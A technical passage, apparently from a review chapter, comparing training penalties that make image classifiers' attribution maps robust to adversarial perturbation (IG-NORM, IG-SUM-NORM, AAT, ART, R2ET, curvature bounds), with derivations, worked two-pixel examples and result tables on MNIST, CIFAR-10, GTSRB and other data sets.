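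To approximate the integral, Chen and colleagues used 50 points between the two images in the gradient step but only 5 or 10 in the attack step, because the attack takes up most of the training time. Even so, one update on MNIST needs gradients at 400 points per image for the attack and at 50 more for the weights. Adversarial training with the same number of steps needs about 41. (*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, from 2026, compares the accuracy, robustness and training time of more recent methods.)

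Training did not converge when the penalty weight ($\lambda$ or $\beta$) was too large, and the attribution maps stayed fragile when it was too small. Chen and colleagues tried 1, 0.1 and 0.01, and kept the value that gave the most stable maps.

### With the plain sum, the method is adversarial training

Suppose $s$ simply adds up the scores and $\lambda = 1$. Completeness then gives

$$\ell(x,y;\theta) + \max_{x'} \sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i^{\ell_y}(x,x') = \ell(x,y;\theta) + \max_{x'} \big\{ \ell(x',y;\theta) - \ell(x,y;\theta) \big\} = \max_{x'} \ell(x',y;\theta)$$

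The right-hand side is the objective that Mądry and colleagues proposed for keeping predictions correct. Adversarial training is therefore a form of attribution training, which is one explanation for why adversarially trained networks tend to have steadier attribution maps than naturally trained ones.

Adversarial training is a weak form of this penalty because positive and negative scores can cancel. In the two-pixel example, the IG scores between the two images were −0.005 and +0.005, because each pixel moves by 0.01 and is the brighter one for half of the path. These scores sum to 0 because the output is the same for both images, so adversarial training has nothing to correct, but their 1-norm is 0.01. In practice, the penalty uses the loss instead of the class score. With class B's score fixed at 0.3, this multiplies both IG scores by about −0.45, so they still cancel, and the 1-norm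 is about 0.0045.

The 1-norm can never be smaller than the absolute value of the sum. It follows that

$$\ell(x,y;\theta) + \max_{x'} \big\|\mathrm{IG}^{\ell_y}(x,x')\big\|_1 \;\ge\; \max_{x'} \ell(x',y;\theta)$$

so with $\lambda$ at 1 or more, a network with a low IG-NORM objective must also have a low loss on attacked images. Chen and colleagues prove a similar bound for a variant that takes attributions at a later layer of the network instead of at the pixels. If that layer is the loss itself, there is only one score, $\ell(x') - \ell(x)$, and the penalty is its absolute value. That penalty limits how much the loss can change in either direction, but it no longer says anything about individual pixels.

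### With a single gradient, it is input-gradient regularisation

The integral can also be replaced by a crude estimate: the gradient at the starting image, multiplied by the distance each pixel moves.

$$\mathrm{IG}_i^{\ell_y}(x,x') \approx (x'_i - x_i)\, \frac{\partial \ell(x,y;\theta)}{\partial x_i}$$

No pixel can move by more than $\epsilon$, so the 1-norm of this estimate is largest when every pixel moves by exactly $\epsilon$. The direction doesn't matter, because the norm ignores signs. The maximum is therefore available without any search:

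$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \sum_i |x'_i - x_i| \left| \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_i} \right| = \epsilon\, \|\nabla_x \ell(x,y;\theta)\|_1$$

This penalizes the size of the input gradient. If the budget instead limits the Euclidean length of the alteration, and $s$ is the squared 1-norm, the same argument (with Hölder's inequality) gives the squared length of the gradient, $\|\nabla_x \ell\|_2^2$. Chen and colleagues trace such penalties to a 1992 paper by Drucker and LeCun, published long before anyone used them to defend networks against attacks.

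The estimate needs the gradient at only one point, so it takes little compute but misses any change in the gradient further along the path. In the two-pixel example, the gradient at $(0.51, 0.50)$ is $(1, 0)$, so the estimate for the class score is $(-0.01, 0)$. The second pixel gets a score of zero, although it determines the output on the second half of the path, and the scores no longer sum to the change in the output.

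### For one-layer networks, the sum and the norm agree

Cancellation needs a network with some depth. For a linear classifier, Chen and colleagues prove that IG-NORM with $\lambda = 1$ and adversarial training are the same objective. The proof applies to two classes, $y = 1$ or $y = -1$, and a loss of the form $g(-y\, w^\top x)$, where $g$ is smooth, convex and never decreasing. Logistic regression is the standard case, with $g(z) = \ln(1 + e^z)$.

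Let $\Delta = x' - x$, $z = -y\, w^\top x$ and $d = -y\, w^\top \Delta$. The alteration raises the argument of $g$ from $z$ to $z + d$, and each pixel's share of the change in the loss is proportional to its share of $d$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i^{\ell_y}(x,x') = \frac{g(z+d) - g(z)}{d}\, \big(-y\, w_i \Delta_i\big)$$

The 1-norm of the scores is the fraction multiplied by $\sum_i |w_i \Delta_i|$. The fraction is the average slope of $g$ between $z$ and $z+d$, which cannot fall as $d$ grows, because $g$ is convex. The sum cannot exceed $\epsilon \|w\|_1$. Moving every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss makes both factors as large as they can be. All the scores are then positive or zero, so nothing cancels and the norm equals the sum. Adding the original loss $g(z)$ gives

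$$g\big(-y\, w^\top x + \epsilon \|w\|_1\big)$$

which is also the worst-case loss in adversarial training. Geometrically, the classifier has to leave a margin of safety around each training image.

This result is odd because a linear classifier's gradient map is the same for every image, yet the penalty is still positive and pushes the weights down.

### The penalty and the map people look at

Ordinarily, a user computes every map from the same baseline, usually a black image. The penalty in Robust Attribution Regularization starts from the training image instead. Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2020), in *FAR*, make this explicit by writing the penalty as a distance between two maps, both with $x$ as the baseline:

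$$\big\|\mathrm{IG}(x, x') - \mathrm{IG}(x, x)\big\|_1 = \big\|\mathrm{IG}(x,x')\big\|_1$$

The second map is always zero, since its path has no length.

The choice of baseline makes a large difference in the two-pixel example. With a black baseline, the maps for the class score are $(0.51, 0)$ and $(0, 0.51)$, and the 1-norm of their difference is 1.02. IG between the two images has a 1-norm of only 0.01. Sarkar, Sarkar and Balasubramanian (2020), in *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness*, treat the two quantities as equal, writing $\mathrm{IG}(x,x')$ as the difference between the black-baseline maps. They are equal for a linear function, but in general only the sums of their entries have to match. In this example, the difference between the maps is $(-0.51, 0.51)$ and IG between the images is $(-0.005, 0.005)$, and both add up to zero.

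A comparison with two linear classifiers shows that this is not only a matter of scale. For the class score, the table gives the largest value each quantity can reach when the original image is $(0.51, 0.50)$ and no pixel changes by more than 0.01.

| | $\max(x_1,x_2)$ | $(x_1+x_2)/2$ | $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-norm of IG between the images | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1-norm of the difference between black-baseline maps | 1.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

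The IG-NORM penalty is the same for all three classifiers, even though the maps of the two linear ones barely change and that of $\max(x_1,x_2)$ reverses. The penalty measures how strongly the output near $x$ responds to the pixels, regardless of sign. Lowering it makes the network less sensitive around its training images, but can make black-baseline maps more stable only indirectly, by changing the weights.

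The usual test differs from the penalty in other ways. Ghorbani and colleagues, whose attack Chen and colleagues used for testing, compute IG scores for the predicted class from a fixed reference image, take their absolute values, and scale them to sum to one. Unlike their attack, the attack step in training doesn't have to preserve the predicted label. The test results are also reported in terms of rankings, which a 1-norm follows only loosely. Wang and Kong's 2022 paper, *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity*, shows three altered versions of one image whose maps are all the same 1-norm distance from the original map but have very different values of Kendall's tau.

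### Results on four data sets

Chen and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, GTSRB (German traffic signs), and Flower (photographs of 17 kinds of flower). They used a network with two convolutional layers for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and a small residual network for GTSRB and Flower. The budget was 0.3 on MNIST and 0.1 on Fashion-MNIST, where brightness runs from 0 to 1, and 8 grey levels out of 255 on GTSRB and Flower. A change of 0.3 is about 77 grey levels, so the MNIST alterations are visible. Top-k intersection and tau are averages over the IG maps of test images that the network classifies correctly, with $k = 1{,}000$ for Flower and $k = 100$ for the rest.

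| Data set | Training | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | Top-k intersection | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Natural | 99.17% | 0.00% | 46.61% | 0.176 |
| | Adversarial | 98.40% | 92.47% | 62.56% | 0.242 |
| | IG-NORM | 98.74% | 81.43% | 71.36% | 0.284 |
| | IG-SUM-NORM | 98.34% | 88.17% | 72.45% | 0.311 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Natural | 90.86% | 0.01% | 39.01% | 0.461 |
| | Adversarial | 85.73% | 73.01% | 46.12% | 0.625 |
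| | IG-NORM | 85.13% | 65.95% | 59.22% | 0.617 |
| | IG-SUM-NORM | 85.44% | 70.26% | 72.08% | 0.675 |
| GTSRB | Natural | 98.57% | 21.05% | 54.16% | 0.679 |
| | Adversarial | 97.59% | 83.24% | 68.85% | 0.752 |
| | IG-NORM | 97.02% | 75.24% | 74.81% | 0.756 |
| | IG-SUM-NORM | 95.68% | 77.12% | 74.04% | 0.768 |
| Flower | Natural | 86.76% | 0.00% | 8.12% | 0.498 |
| | Adversarial | 83.82% | 41.91% | 55.87% | 0.778 |
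| | IG-NORM | 85.29% | 24.26% | 64.68% | 0.759 |
| | IG-SUM-NORM | 82.35% | 47.06% | 66.33% | 0.797 |

IG-SUM-NORM produces more stable attribution maps than adversarial training on all four data sets, by both measures. The new penalty's share of the improvement varies by data set. On Flower, adversarial training alone raises top-k intersection from 8.12% to 55.87%, and IG-SUM-NORM adds another ten points. On Fashion-MNIST, adversarial training adds only seven points, and the penalty adds another 26.

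IG-NORM is less consistent. It beats adversarial training on top-k intersection on every data set, but its tau is slightly lower on Fashion-MNIST and Flower. Its robust accuracy is also lower on every data set, most clearly on Flower, where it is 24.26% against 41.91%. Chen and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1 on Flower and 1 on the other data sets, so the bound that ties IG-NORM to the loss on attacked images doesn't apply to Flower, which may partly explain the gap.

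IG-SUM-NORM lowers accuracy by between 0.8 and 5.4 percentage points compared with natural training. Adversarial training lowers it nearly as much on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The high robust accuracy of IG-SUM-NORM on Flower is weak evidence that it protects predictions better, because the test set has only 136 photographs and the difference between 41.91% and 47.06% is seven of them.

Some of the margins are also sensitive to training details. Chen and colleagues trained IG-NORM on MNIST with ten different values of $m$, the number of points used to approximate the integral in the gradient step. Top-k intersection varied between 59.70% and 71.36% without a trend, and the finest approximation, with 100 points, gave the lowest value. If only the approximation had changed, the results should have settled as $m$ grew. The table reports the best of the ten results, from $m = 50$, while the worst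 would have put IG-NORM below adversarial training.

The advantage of IG-SUM-NORM over adversarial training also depends on the kind of attribution map. When Chen and colleagues attacked and compared plain input gradients instead of IG maps, IG-SUM-NORM still did better on three data sets. But on Fashion-MNIST, where its advantage with IG was largest, its top-k intersection was lower than that of adversarial training (54.91% against 58.37%).

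A reviewer for NeurIPS 2019, which accepted the paper, objected that the reported measures were "bound to improve given the constraints". This is too strong, since the penalty and the test use different baselines and IG-NORM fell behind on tau twice. But the experiments test a property close to the one the model is trained for, and they leave open whether the maps are right.

The main result held when Wang and Kong retrained the methods with different networks and attacked them for 200 steps. On MNIST, top-k intersection was 34% for adversarial training, 36% for IG-NORM and 42% for IG-SUM-NORM. The corresponding figures were 32%, 52% and 57% on Fashion-MNIST, and 72%, 74% and 79% on CIFAR-10. IG-SUM-NORM scored highest and adversarial training lowest of the three methods on every dataset, although IG-NORM beat adversarial training by only 2 percentage points on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10,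 TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between the predictions for the original and the attacked image, reached 78% without an attribution penalty.

### A penalty that stayed large

Training did not bring the attribution penalty close to zero. On MNIST, the classification loss for IG-NORM was typically about 1 when training stopped, while the attribution penalty was still between 10 and 20. With $\lambda = 1$, the penalty therefore made up more than nine tenths of the objective. Discussing all their experiments, Chen and colleagues put the remaining penalty at tens to hundreds.

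The paper offers two possible explanations. The first is that the method needs second derivatives, which may be numerically unstable in deep networks. It reports that the path of gradient descent became very erratic with more layers. The second is that the network architecture may be inherently unsuited to stable attributions, in which case a better optimiser would not be enough. A NeurIPS reviewer asked whether "architecture" meant neural networks in general or the particular ones in the paper.

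The experiments don't separate the two explanations. One could test them by training the same network with a more reliable optimiser, or by keeping the optimiser and replacing ReLU with a smooth activation, and checking whether the penalty falls. The scores in the table come from training that only partly minimised the penalty, so they don't show how stable the maps would be if the penalty were close to zero.

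## What do later attribution penalties add to the plain size of the change?

The 1-norm in Robust Attribution Regularization adds up the sizes of the attribution changes at all pixels. This sum can fall without the map becoming more stable. If all of a network's class scores shrink to a tenth, so do its attributions and this sum, but an attack reorders the pixels as before. The 1-norm also counts a change at an unimportant pixel as much as an equal change at the most important one. Later penalties compare the pattern of two maps instead of their size, favour maps of a certain shape, or protect the order of the top pixels.

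### Correlation in place of distance

Ivankay and colleagues wrote a general objective, FAR, that leaves open both the attribution map $A$ and the measure $D$ of how different two maps are:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\, \ell(x,y;\theta) + \lambda \max_{\|x'-x\| \le \epsilon} D\big(A(x'),\, T(x)\big) \Big]$$

Here $T(x)$ is normally the network's own map of the unaltered image, though a developer could supply a target map instead. A second version moves the classification loss inside the maximisation, so the network also learns to classify the altered image. This version is adversarial training when $\lambda = 0$.

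In their experiments, Ivankay and colleagues used IG from a black baseline, which is the map people look at, and set $D = (1 - r)/2$, where $r$ is the Pearson correlation between the two maps. In the two-pixel example, the maps $(0.51, 0)$ and $(0, 0.51)$ have a correlation of −1, so $D$ is 1, its maximum. The penalty of Chen, Wu and colleagues is very small for the same reversal. The first version of the objective is called AAT and the second AdvAAT. The table gives averages over three runs. Restricted ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

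| Data set | Training | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | Top-k intersection | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Natural | 99.4% | 12.1% | 43% | 0.10 |
| | Adversarial | 98.9% | 92.7% | 52% | 0.19 |
| | AAT | 98.4% | 0.0% | 76% | 0.72 |
| | AdvAAT | 98.7% | 77.1% | 77% | 0.73 |
| Restricted ImageNet | Natural | 89.1% | 0.0% | 8% | 0.20 |
| | Adversarial | 80.0% | 68.2% | 81% | 0.78 |
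| | AAT | 88.4% | 0.02% | 91% | 0.78 |
| | AdvAAT | 80.2% | 61.1% | 90% | 0.79 |

AAT's maps are almost as stable as AdvAAT's, but attacks on the label nearly always succeed. A 1-norm penalty would make this difficult, because by completeness the class score can't change by more than the 1-norm of the change in the map. Correlation doesn't limit the score in this way. If every attribution falls to a tenth of its value, the correlation with the original map is still 1, although the score has dropped by nine tenths (taking the score of the black image as zero). Correlation penalties therefore need to be combined with an adversarial loss if the predictions are to withstand attack too. They can also lower accuracy. On CIFAR-10, AAT reached 73.7%, compared with 89.9% for natural training and 80.3% for adversarial training.

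Wang and Kong add $\lambda(1 - \cos)$ to an existing adversarial loss, where $\cos$ is the cosine of the angle between the two IG maps. They prove that, under certain assumptions about how two altered maps are related, the map with the higher cosine also has the higher expected Kendall's tau. For a one-layer ReLU network with random weights, they show that the cosine depends on how often the same units are active for both images. For example, the two-pixel classifier's map reverses because its only ReLU unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, switches off between the two images.

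### Pulling the gradient towards the image

In Attributional Robustness Training (ART), Singh and colleagues compare the input gradient with the photograph. They start from the triangle inequality. With $g(x)$ as the gradient of the correct class score,

$$\max_\delta \|g(x+\delta) - g(x)\| \;\le\; 2 \max_\delta \|g(x+\delta) - (x+\delta)\| + \max_\delta \|\delta\|$$

If the gradient is close to the image everywhere within the budget, two nearby gradients must be close to each other, because the images are. The loss that ART actually minimises is different. It uses the cosine distance $d(g, x) = 1 - \cos(g, x)$ and two gradients, $g^y$ for the correct class and $g^r$ for the runner-up, the wrong class with the highest score:

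$$L_{\text{attr}}(x, y) = \log\Big(1 + \exp\big(d(g^y, x) - d(g^r, x)\big)\Big)$$

This is a triplet loss. It pulls the correct class's gradient towards the image and pushes the runner-up's away.

Each training step starts from a random point within 8 grey levels of the image. Three gradient steps alter the image to raise $L_{\text{attr}}$, which makes the correct class's gradient resemble the image less, compared with how much the runner-up class's gradient resembles it. The training step then updates the weights to lower the classification loss plus half of $L_{\text{attr}}$, both computed on the altered image. For the attribution term, softplus replaces ReLU to provide second derivatives. ART does not compute IG during training.

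The bound only weakly supports this loss, because its derivation works for any reference image, not just the photograph. With an all-black reference, the derivation would only justify making the gradients small. Singh and colleagues chose the photograph because earlier work had found that the gradients of adversarially trained networks resemble the image.

Using angles instead of distances still bounds the gradient's direction, but only loosely. If the gradient always stays within 26 degrees of the image (a cosine of 0.9), the gradients of two nearly identical images can still differ by about 52 degrees. The runner-up term loosens the bound further, because the loss depends only on the difference between two distances. The loss is 0.31 when the correct-class gradient matches the image exactly and the runner-up gradient is unrelated to it (distances 0 and 1). It is also 0.31 when the correct-class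 gradient is unrelated to the image and the runner-up gradient points in the opposite direction from the image (distances 1 and 2).

Singh and colleagues compared the alternatives on CIFAR-10:

| Quantity penalised | Top-k intersection | Kendall's tau | Accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the gradient | 74.78% | 0.714 | 91.34% | 15.15% |
| Euclidean distance from gradient to image | 68.41% | 0.698 | 91.66% | 16.64% |
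| Cosine distance from gradient to image | 91.25% | 0.893 | 89.21% | 35.95% |
| Full triplet loss | 92.90% | 0.918 | 89.84% | 37.50% |

Minimising the distance in the bound worked less well than penalising the change in the gradient directly, so the bound can't be the reason ART succeeds. Most of the gain came from switching to angles. Singh and colleagues think angles help because gradients and images differ greatly in scale.

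ART's main results, for attacks on IG maps, are less uniform:

| Data set | Training | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | Top-k intersection | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Natural | 95.26% | 0% | 40.25% | 0.492 |
| | Adversarial | 87.32% | 44.07% | 69.00% | 0.723 |
| | ART | 89.84% | 37.58% | 92.90% | 0.918 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | Natural | 95.66% | 0% | 60.43% | 0.565 |
| | Adversarial | 92.84% | 50.12% | 39.67% | 0.556 |
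| | ART | 95.47% | 43.56% | 61.37% | 0.726 |
| GTSRB | Natural | 99.43% | 19.9% | 68.74% | 0.765 |
| | Adversarial | 98.36% | 87.49% | 86.13% | 0.884 |
| | ART | 98.47% | 84.66% | 91.96% | 0.893 |
| Flower | Natural | 93.91% | 0% | 38.22% | 0.564 |
| | Adversarial | 92.64% | 69.85% | 80.84% | 0.841 |
| | ART | 93.21% | 33.08% | 79.84% | 0.849 |

On Flower, ART's top-k intersection is a point below adversarial training's, and its robust accuracy is less than half as high. On SVHN, ART beats natural training by less than a point on top-k intersection, though by much more on tau. On all four data sets, ART is more accurate than adversarial training on ordinary images but has lower robust accuracy. Singh and colleagues tried choosing the altered image to raise the classification loss as well. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose to 52.31%, but top-k intersection fell to 74.24%.

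ART was more robust than adversarial training to targeted attacks, which try to give one image the attribution map of another. On CIFAR-10, its top-k intersection was 70.64%, compared with 31.81% for adversarial training.

ART also made gradient maps, the kind it trains, better at locating objects. Singh and colleagues used the gradient maps of a ResNet-50 to draw boxes around birds, and counted a box as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least half of their combined area. ART got 82.65% of the boxes right, adversarial training 66.73% and natural training 50.2%. The improvement did not extend to class activation maps from the same networks, with which ART scored 58.87% and natural training 60.37%.

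### When the object is dark

Sarkar and colleagues criticize ART for drawing attribution away from the object when the object is darker than its surroundings or when bright pixels appear elsewhere. In a photograph of a crow against a pale sky, for example, a gradient that resembles the image has its largest values in the sky rather than on the crow.

Ivankay and colleagues also point out that a black pixel contributes nothing to the dot product between gradient and image, whatever its gradient, and conclude that the loss gives such pixels no guidance. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because a black pixel's gradient still adds to the length of the gradient vector, so the cosine favours making it small. But the guidance depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. If brightness runs from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, the loss favours a negative gradient at the same pixel.

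In their experiments, ART did poorly on MNIST, where most pixels are black. Its top-k intersection was 52%, against 76% for AAT, and changing the brightness scale raised it only to 58%. On Restricted ImageNet, ART and AAT had similar top-k intersections (92% and 91%), and ART had a higher tau (0.86 against 0.78). These results fit the objection, although the digits differ from the photographs in many other ways.

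### Concentrating the map and weighting its changes

Sarkar and colleagues keep the attack of Chen, Wu and colleagues, which searches for an altered image $x'$ with a high loss and a large attribution change. When updating the weights, they replace the plain 1-norm of that change with two terms.

The first, the contrastive regulariser, concerns the shape of the maps. A softmax over the pixels turns the correct class's IG map at $x'$ into a distribution $P_y$, and the runner-up's into $P_r$. With $u$ as the uniform distribution, in which all pixels have equal shares,

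$$L_{\text{contrast}} = \mathrm{KL}(u \,\|\, P_r) - \mathrm{KL}(u \,\|\, P_y)$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Lowering this term flattens the runner-up's map and concentrates the correct class's map on fewer pixels. Sarkar and colleagues reason that an object usually fills only part of a picture. The term doesn't specify which part, and its value stays the same if the scores in a map trade places.

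The second term weights the changes. Let $A_i$ be the original attribution of pixel $i$ and $\Delta A_i$ its change:

$$L_{\text{weighted}} = \sum_{i:\; A_i \Delta A_i < 0} |\Delta A_i| \;+ \sum_{i:\; A_i \Delta A_i \ge 0} |A_i\, \Delta A_i|$$

The penalty equals the full size of a change that works against the pixel's original role. For a change that reinforces the role, the penalty is smaller at unimportant pixels than at important ones. For a pixel with an attribution of 0.10, a fall of 0.02 adds a penalty of 0.02, while a rise of 0.02 adds only 0.002. But if an unimportant pixel rises from 0.01 to 0.11, the penalty is only 0.001, even though that pixel now outranks the one at 0.10.

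The ablations show how much each part contributes to top-k intersection. The networks match those of Chen, Wu and colleagues, whose stronger method is IG-SUM-NORM.

| Penalty | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG-SUM-NORM | 72.45% | 72.08% | 66.33% |
| Contrastive term only | 76.62% | 78.77% | 67.95% |
| Weighted term only | 77.88% | 79.11% | 68.41% |
| Contrastive term and unweighted 1-norm | 79.00% | 79.89% | 68.71% |
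| Both new terms | 81.00% | 81.50% | 69.50% |

The contrastive term doesn't compare two maps, yet on its own it gave more stable maps than IG-SUM-NORM. The attack step still searched for images that change the attributions. Weighting the changes by importance added 2.0 points on MNIST, 1.6 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.8 on Flower, so it doesn't account for most of the improvement. On GTSRB, the full method reached 77.15%, against 74.04% for IG-SUM-NORM. Accuracy and robust accuracy were also slightly higher than with IG-SUM-NORM on all four data sets.

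Sarkar and colleagues checked the quality of the maps by asking ten people which of three was truest to the object: one from adversarial training, one from the method of Chen, Wu and colleagues, or one from their own method. Their method won 40% of the choices on MNIST, 40% on Fashion-MNIST (a tie with Chen, Wu and colleagues), 50% on GTSRB and 70% on Flower. With ten people, a lead of 40% to 30% is a difference of one person, so only the Flower result is at all clear. The survey also measures what looks right to people, who can't see which pixels the network used.

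### Protecting the order of the top pixels

Top-k intersection depends only on which pixels lead the ranking. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Ranking Explanations*, build a penalty called R2ET on that fact. For pixels $i$ and $j$, they define the gap

$$h_{ij}(x) = g_i(x) - g_j(x)$$

where $g$ is the input gradient of the predicted class's probability. Pixel $i$ ranks above pixel $j$ as long as the gap is positive. The "thickness" of the pair is the share of the straight path from $x$ to a nearby image on which the order holds, averaged over many nearby images. This share is hard to optimise because it jumps whenever two pixels swap places, so Chen, Guo and colleagues use the average gap along the path instead. They count only pairs with one pixel inside the top $k$ and one outside.

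Sampling paths for every training image would be slow. They therefore derive a lower bound that needs only the image itself:

$$\text{average gap} \;\ge\; h_{ij}(x) - \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\, \|H_i(x) - H_j(x)\|_2$$

Here $H_i$ is the row of the Hessian that describes how pixel $i$'s gradient changes with the image. To raise the bound, training must widen the gaps and reduce the curvature:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\, \ell(x,y;\theta) - \lambda_1 \sum_{i \le k < j} h_{ij}(x) + \lambda_2 \|H(x)\|_2 \Big]$$

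with the pixels numbered in order of importance. The method needs no attack during training. *Training for Stable Explanation for Free*, a later paper on R2ET, also gives the risk of an arms race as a reason to avoid training against attacks.

The bound assumes that the Hessian at $x$ describes the whole neighbourhood, which is false near a kink. In the two-pixel example, the Hessian at $(0.51, 0.50)$ is zero and the gap is 1, so the bound implies an average gap of at least 1. But on the way to $(0.50, 0.51)$, the gap is 1 for the first half and −1 for the second, so the average is 0. The gap term also rewards large differences between the pixels' attributions, not only stability. It scores the classifier $x_1$, with a gap of 1, better than $(x_1 + x_2)/2$, with a gap of 0, though neither classifier's attribution map ever changes.

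The table gives top-k intersection for gradient maps under an attack that targets the ranking. The MNIST network compares two digits instead of classifying one, and ADHD is a dataset of brain-connectivity graphs.

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ADHD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 59.0% | 66.5% | 45.5% |
| Adversarial (single-step attack) | 56.0% | 61.6% | 59.4% |
| Curvature term only | 85.2% | 77.1% | 58.2% |
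| Gap term only | 82.8% | 67.3% | 60.7% |
| Both terms (R2ET) | 85.7% | 75.0% | 71.6% |

Chen, Guo and colleagues argue that reducing curvature is not enough to protect a ranking. The ADHD results support this, as do two of their three tabular datasets, where the curvature term did no better than natural training and the gap term did best. On a second set of brain graphs, however, the curvature term alone scored highest, at 75.0% against 71.5% for R2ET. The image results don't support the claim either. The curvature term alone came within half a point of R2ET on MNIST and beat it on CIFAR-10, although a variant that compares only pixels near the cut-off reached 78.0%.

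It is unknown how R2ET compares with the other penalties. In the longer account of the method, *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022), Chen, Guo and colleagues say they left out ART, FAR and the method of Sarkar and colleagues because these take so long to train. They also acknowledge that R2ET doesn't consistently perform best.

### Comparisons on the same network

Scores from different papers are hard to compare because the network has a large effect. Chen, Wu and colleagues used a small residual network for Flower, on which adversarial training had a top-k intersection of 55.87%. Singh and colleagues used a much wider one, with different training settings, and adversarial training scored 80.84%. That is higher than IG-SUM-NORM's 66.33%, which Singh and colleagues copied from results on the smaller network. The method of Sarkar and colleagues rose from 69.50% to 95.50% on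 Flower when they switched to the wider network, and from 77.15% to 92.14% on GTSRB. With the wider network, it led ART by only 0.2 points on GTSRB.

Even the method for setting a network's random starting weights affects how well its attributions resist attack. Ivankay and colleagues trained the same MNIST network with seven such methods and attacked its gradient maps. With adversarial training, robust accuracy stayed between 89% and 94%, but top-k intersection ranged from 11% to 40%. With AAT, top-k intersection varied less, from 30% to 39%.

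When Wang and Kong retrained the 1-norm penalties, they tested some of the newer methods the same way. The table gives top-k intersection, with Kendall's tau in brackets.

| Training | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 32% (0.10) | 43% (0.19) | 47% (0.17) |
| Adversarial | 34% (0.18) | 32% (0.15) | 72% (0.56) |
| TRADES | 36% (0.21) | 57% (0.26) | 78% (0.69) |
| IG-SUM-NORM | 42% (0.22) | 57% (0.41) | 79% (0.69) |
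| ART | 30% (0.14) | 32% (0.21) | 70% (0.69) |
| AdvAAT | 52% (0.38) | 74% (0.58) | 72% (0.55) |
| TRADES with cosine penalty | 56% (0.45) | 81% (0.66) | 80% (0.69) |

On the two grey-scale data sets, the penalties on correlation and angle do far better than the 1-norm, while ART has a lower top-k intersection than natural training. On CIFAR-10, the differences nearly vanish. The cosine penalty raises the top-k intersection of TRADES by two points and barely changes its tau, and AdvAAT does no better than adversarial training. The cosine penalty doesn't help every adversarial method, since adding it to standard adversarial training on MNIST lowered top-k intersection from 34.35% to 33.40%. Wang and Kong designed the best-performing method in the table, and the comparison doesn't include the penalties of Sarkar and colleagues.

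Two papers from 2026 aim for stability without comparing maps. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* obtains it from the learning dynamics of ordinary gradient descent, with almost no extra computation. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* combines adversarial training with a Gaussian blur inside the network. It reports that adversarial training alone makes maps sparser and steadier under small changes to the image, but that the maps can still change when the class scores barely change. The blur reduced this problem on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet. 65 participants rated the resulting maps as more sufficient and trustworthy.

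## Why does curvature make attributions unstable, and how is it penalised?

Most of the penalties described so far compare the maps of two images, so training requires finding or generating a second image. The curvature term in R2ET needs only one image. If the input gradient changes slowly around that image, an attacker cannot change the gradient map much with any small alteration.

### The Hessian limits how far the map can move

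Let $g(x) = \nabla_x f(x)$ be the gradient map and $H(x)$ the Hessian, whose entry $H_{ij}$ is the second derivative of $f$ with respect to pixels $i$ and $j$. A Taylor expansion of the gradient gives, for a small alteration $\delta$,

$$g(x+\delta) - g(x) \approx H(x)\,\delta$$

The length of $H\delta$ is at most $\|H\|_2 \|\delta\|_2$. The spectral norm $\|H\|_2$ is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector, which for a Hessian is its largest eigenvalue in absolute terms. The exact change adds up the Hessian along the whole line between the two images:

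$$g(x+\delta) - g(x) = \int_0^1 H(x+t\delta)\,\delta\,dt, \qquad \|g(x+\delta) - g(x)\|_2 \le \max_{0\le t\le 1}\|H(x+t\delta)\|_2\,\|\delta\|_2$$

*Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues, 2020) proves a similar bound for curved paths. It uses the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. This norm is never smaller than the spectral norm, so the bound still holds but is looser.

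IG depends on curvature too. For a one-layer network $f(x) = h(w^\top x)$, let $S$ be the largest slope of $h$ and $M$ its largest second derivative. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* shows that the gradient map changes by at most $M\|w\|^2\|\delta\|$, and IG from a baseline $x^0$ by at most

$$\Big(S\|w\| + \tfrac12 M \|w\|^2 \|x - x^0\|\Big)\|\delta\|$$

The term with $S$ remains even if the network is linear, because IG multiplies the gradient by each pixel's distance from the baseline.

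### A smoother maximum

A smooth function of nearly the same shape as the two-pixel classifier $\max(x_1, x_2)$ is

$$f_b(x_1,x_2) = \tfrac1b \log\big(e^{b x_1} + e^{b x_2}\big)$$

which approaches the maximum as $b$ grows. Its gradient is $(p, 1-p)$ with $p = 1/(1+e^{-b(x_1-x_2)})$, and the norm of its Hessian is $2b\,p(1-p)$. The norm peaks at $b/2$, where the two pixels are equally bright. The table uses the same two images as before, $(0.51, 0.50)$ and $(0.50, 0.51)$.

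| | $\max(x_1,x_2)$ | $b = 1000$ | $b = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output at both images | 0.510 | 0.510 | 0.574 |
| Gradient at the original | (1, 0) | (1.000, 0.000) | (0.525, 0.475) |
| Gradient at the altered image | (0, 1) | (0.000, 1.000) | (0.475, 0.525) |
| IG of the original from black | (0.51, 0) | (0.475, 0.035) | (0.261, 0.244) |
| Hessian norm at the original | 0 | 0.09 | 4.99 |
| Largest Hessian norm between the images | no finite value | 500 | 5 |

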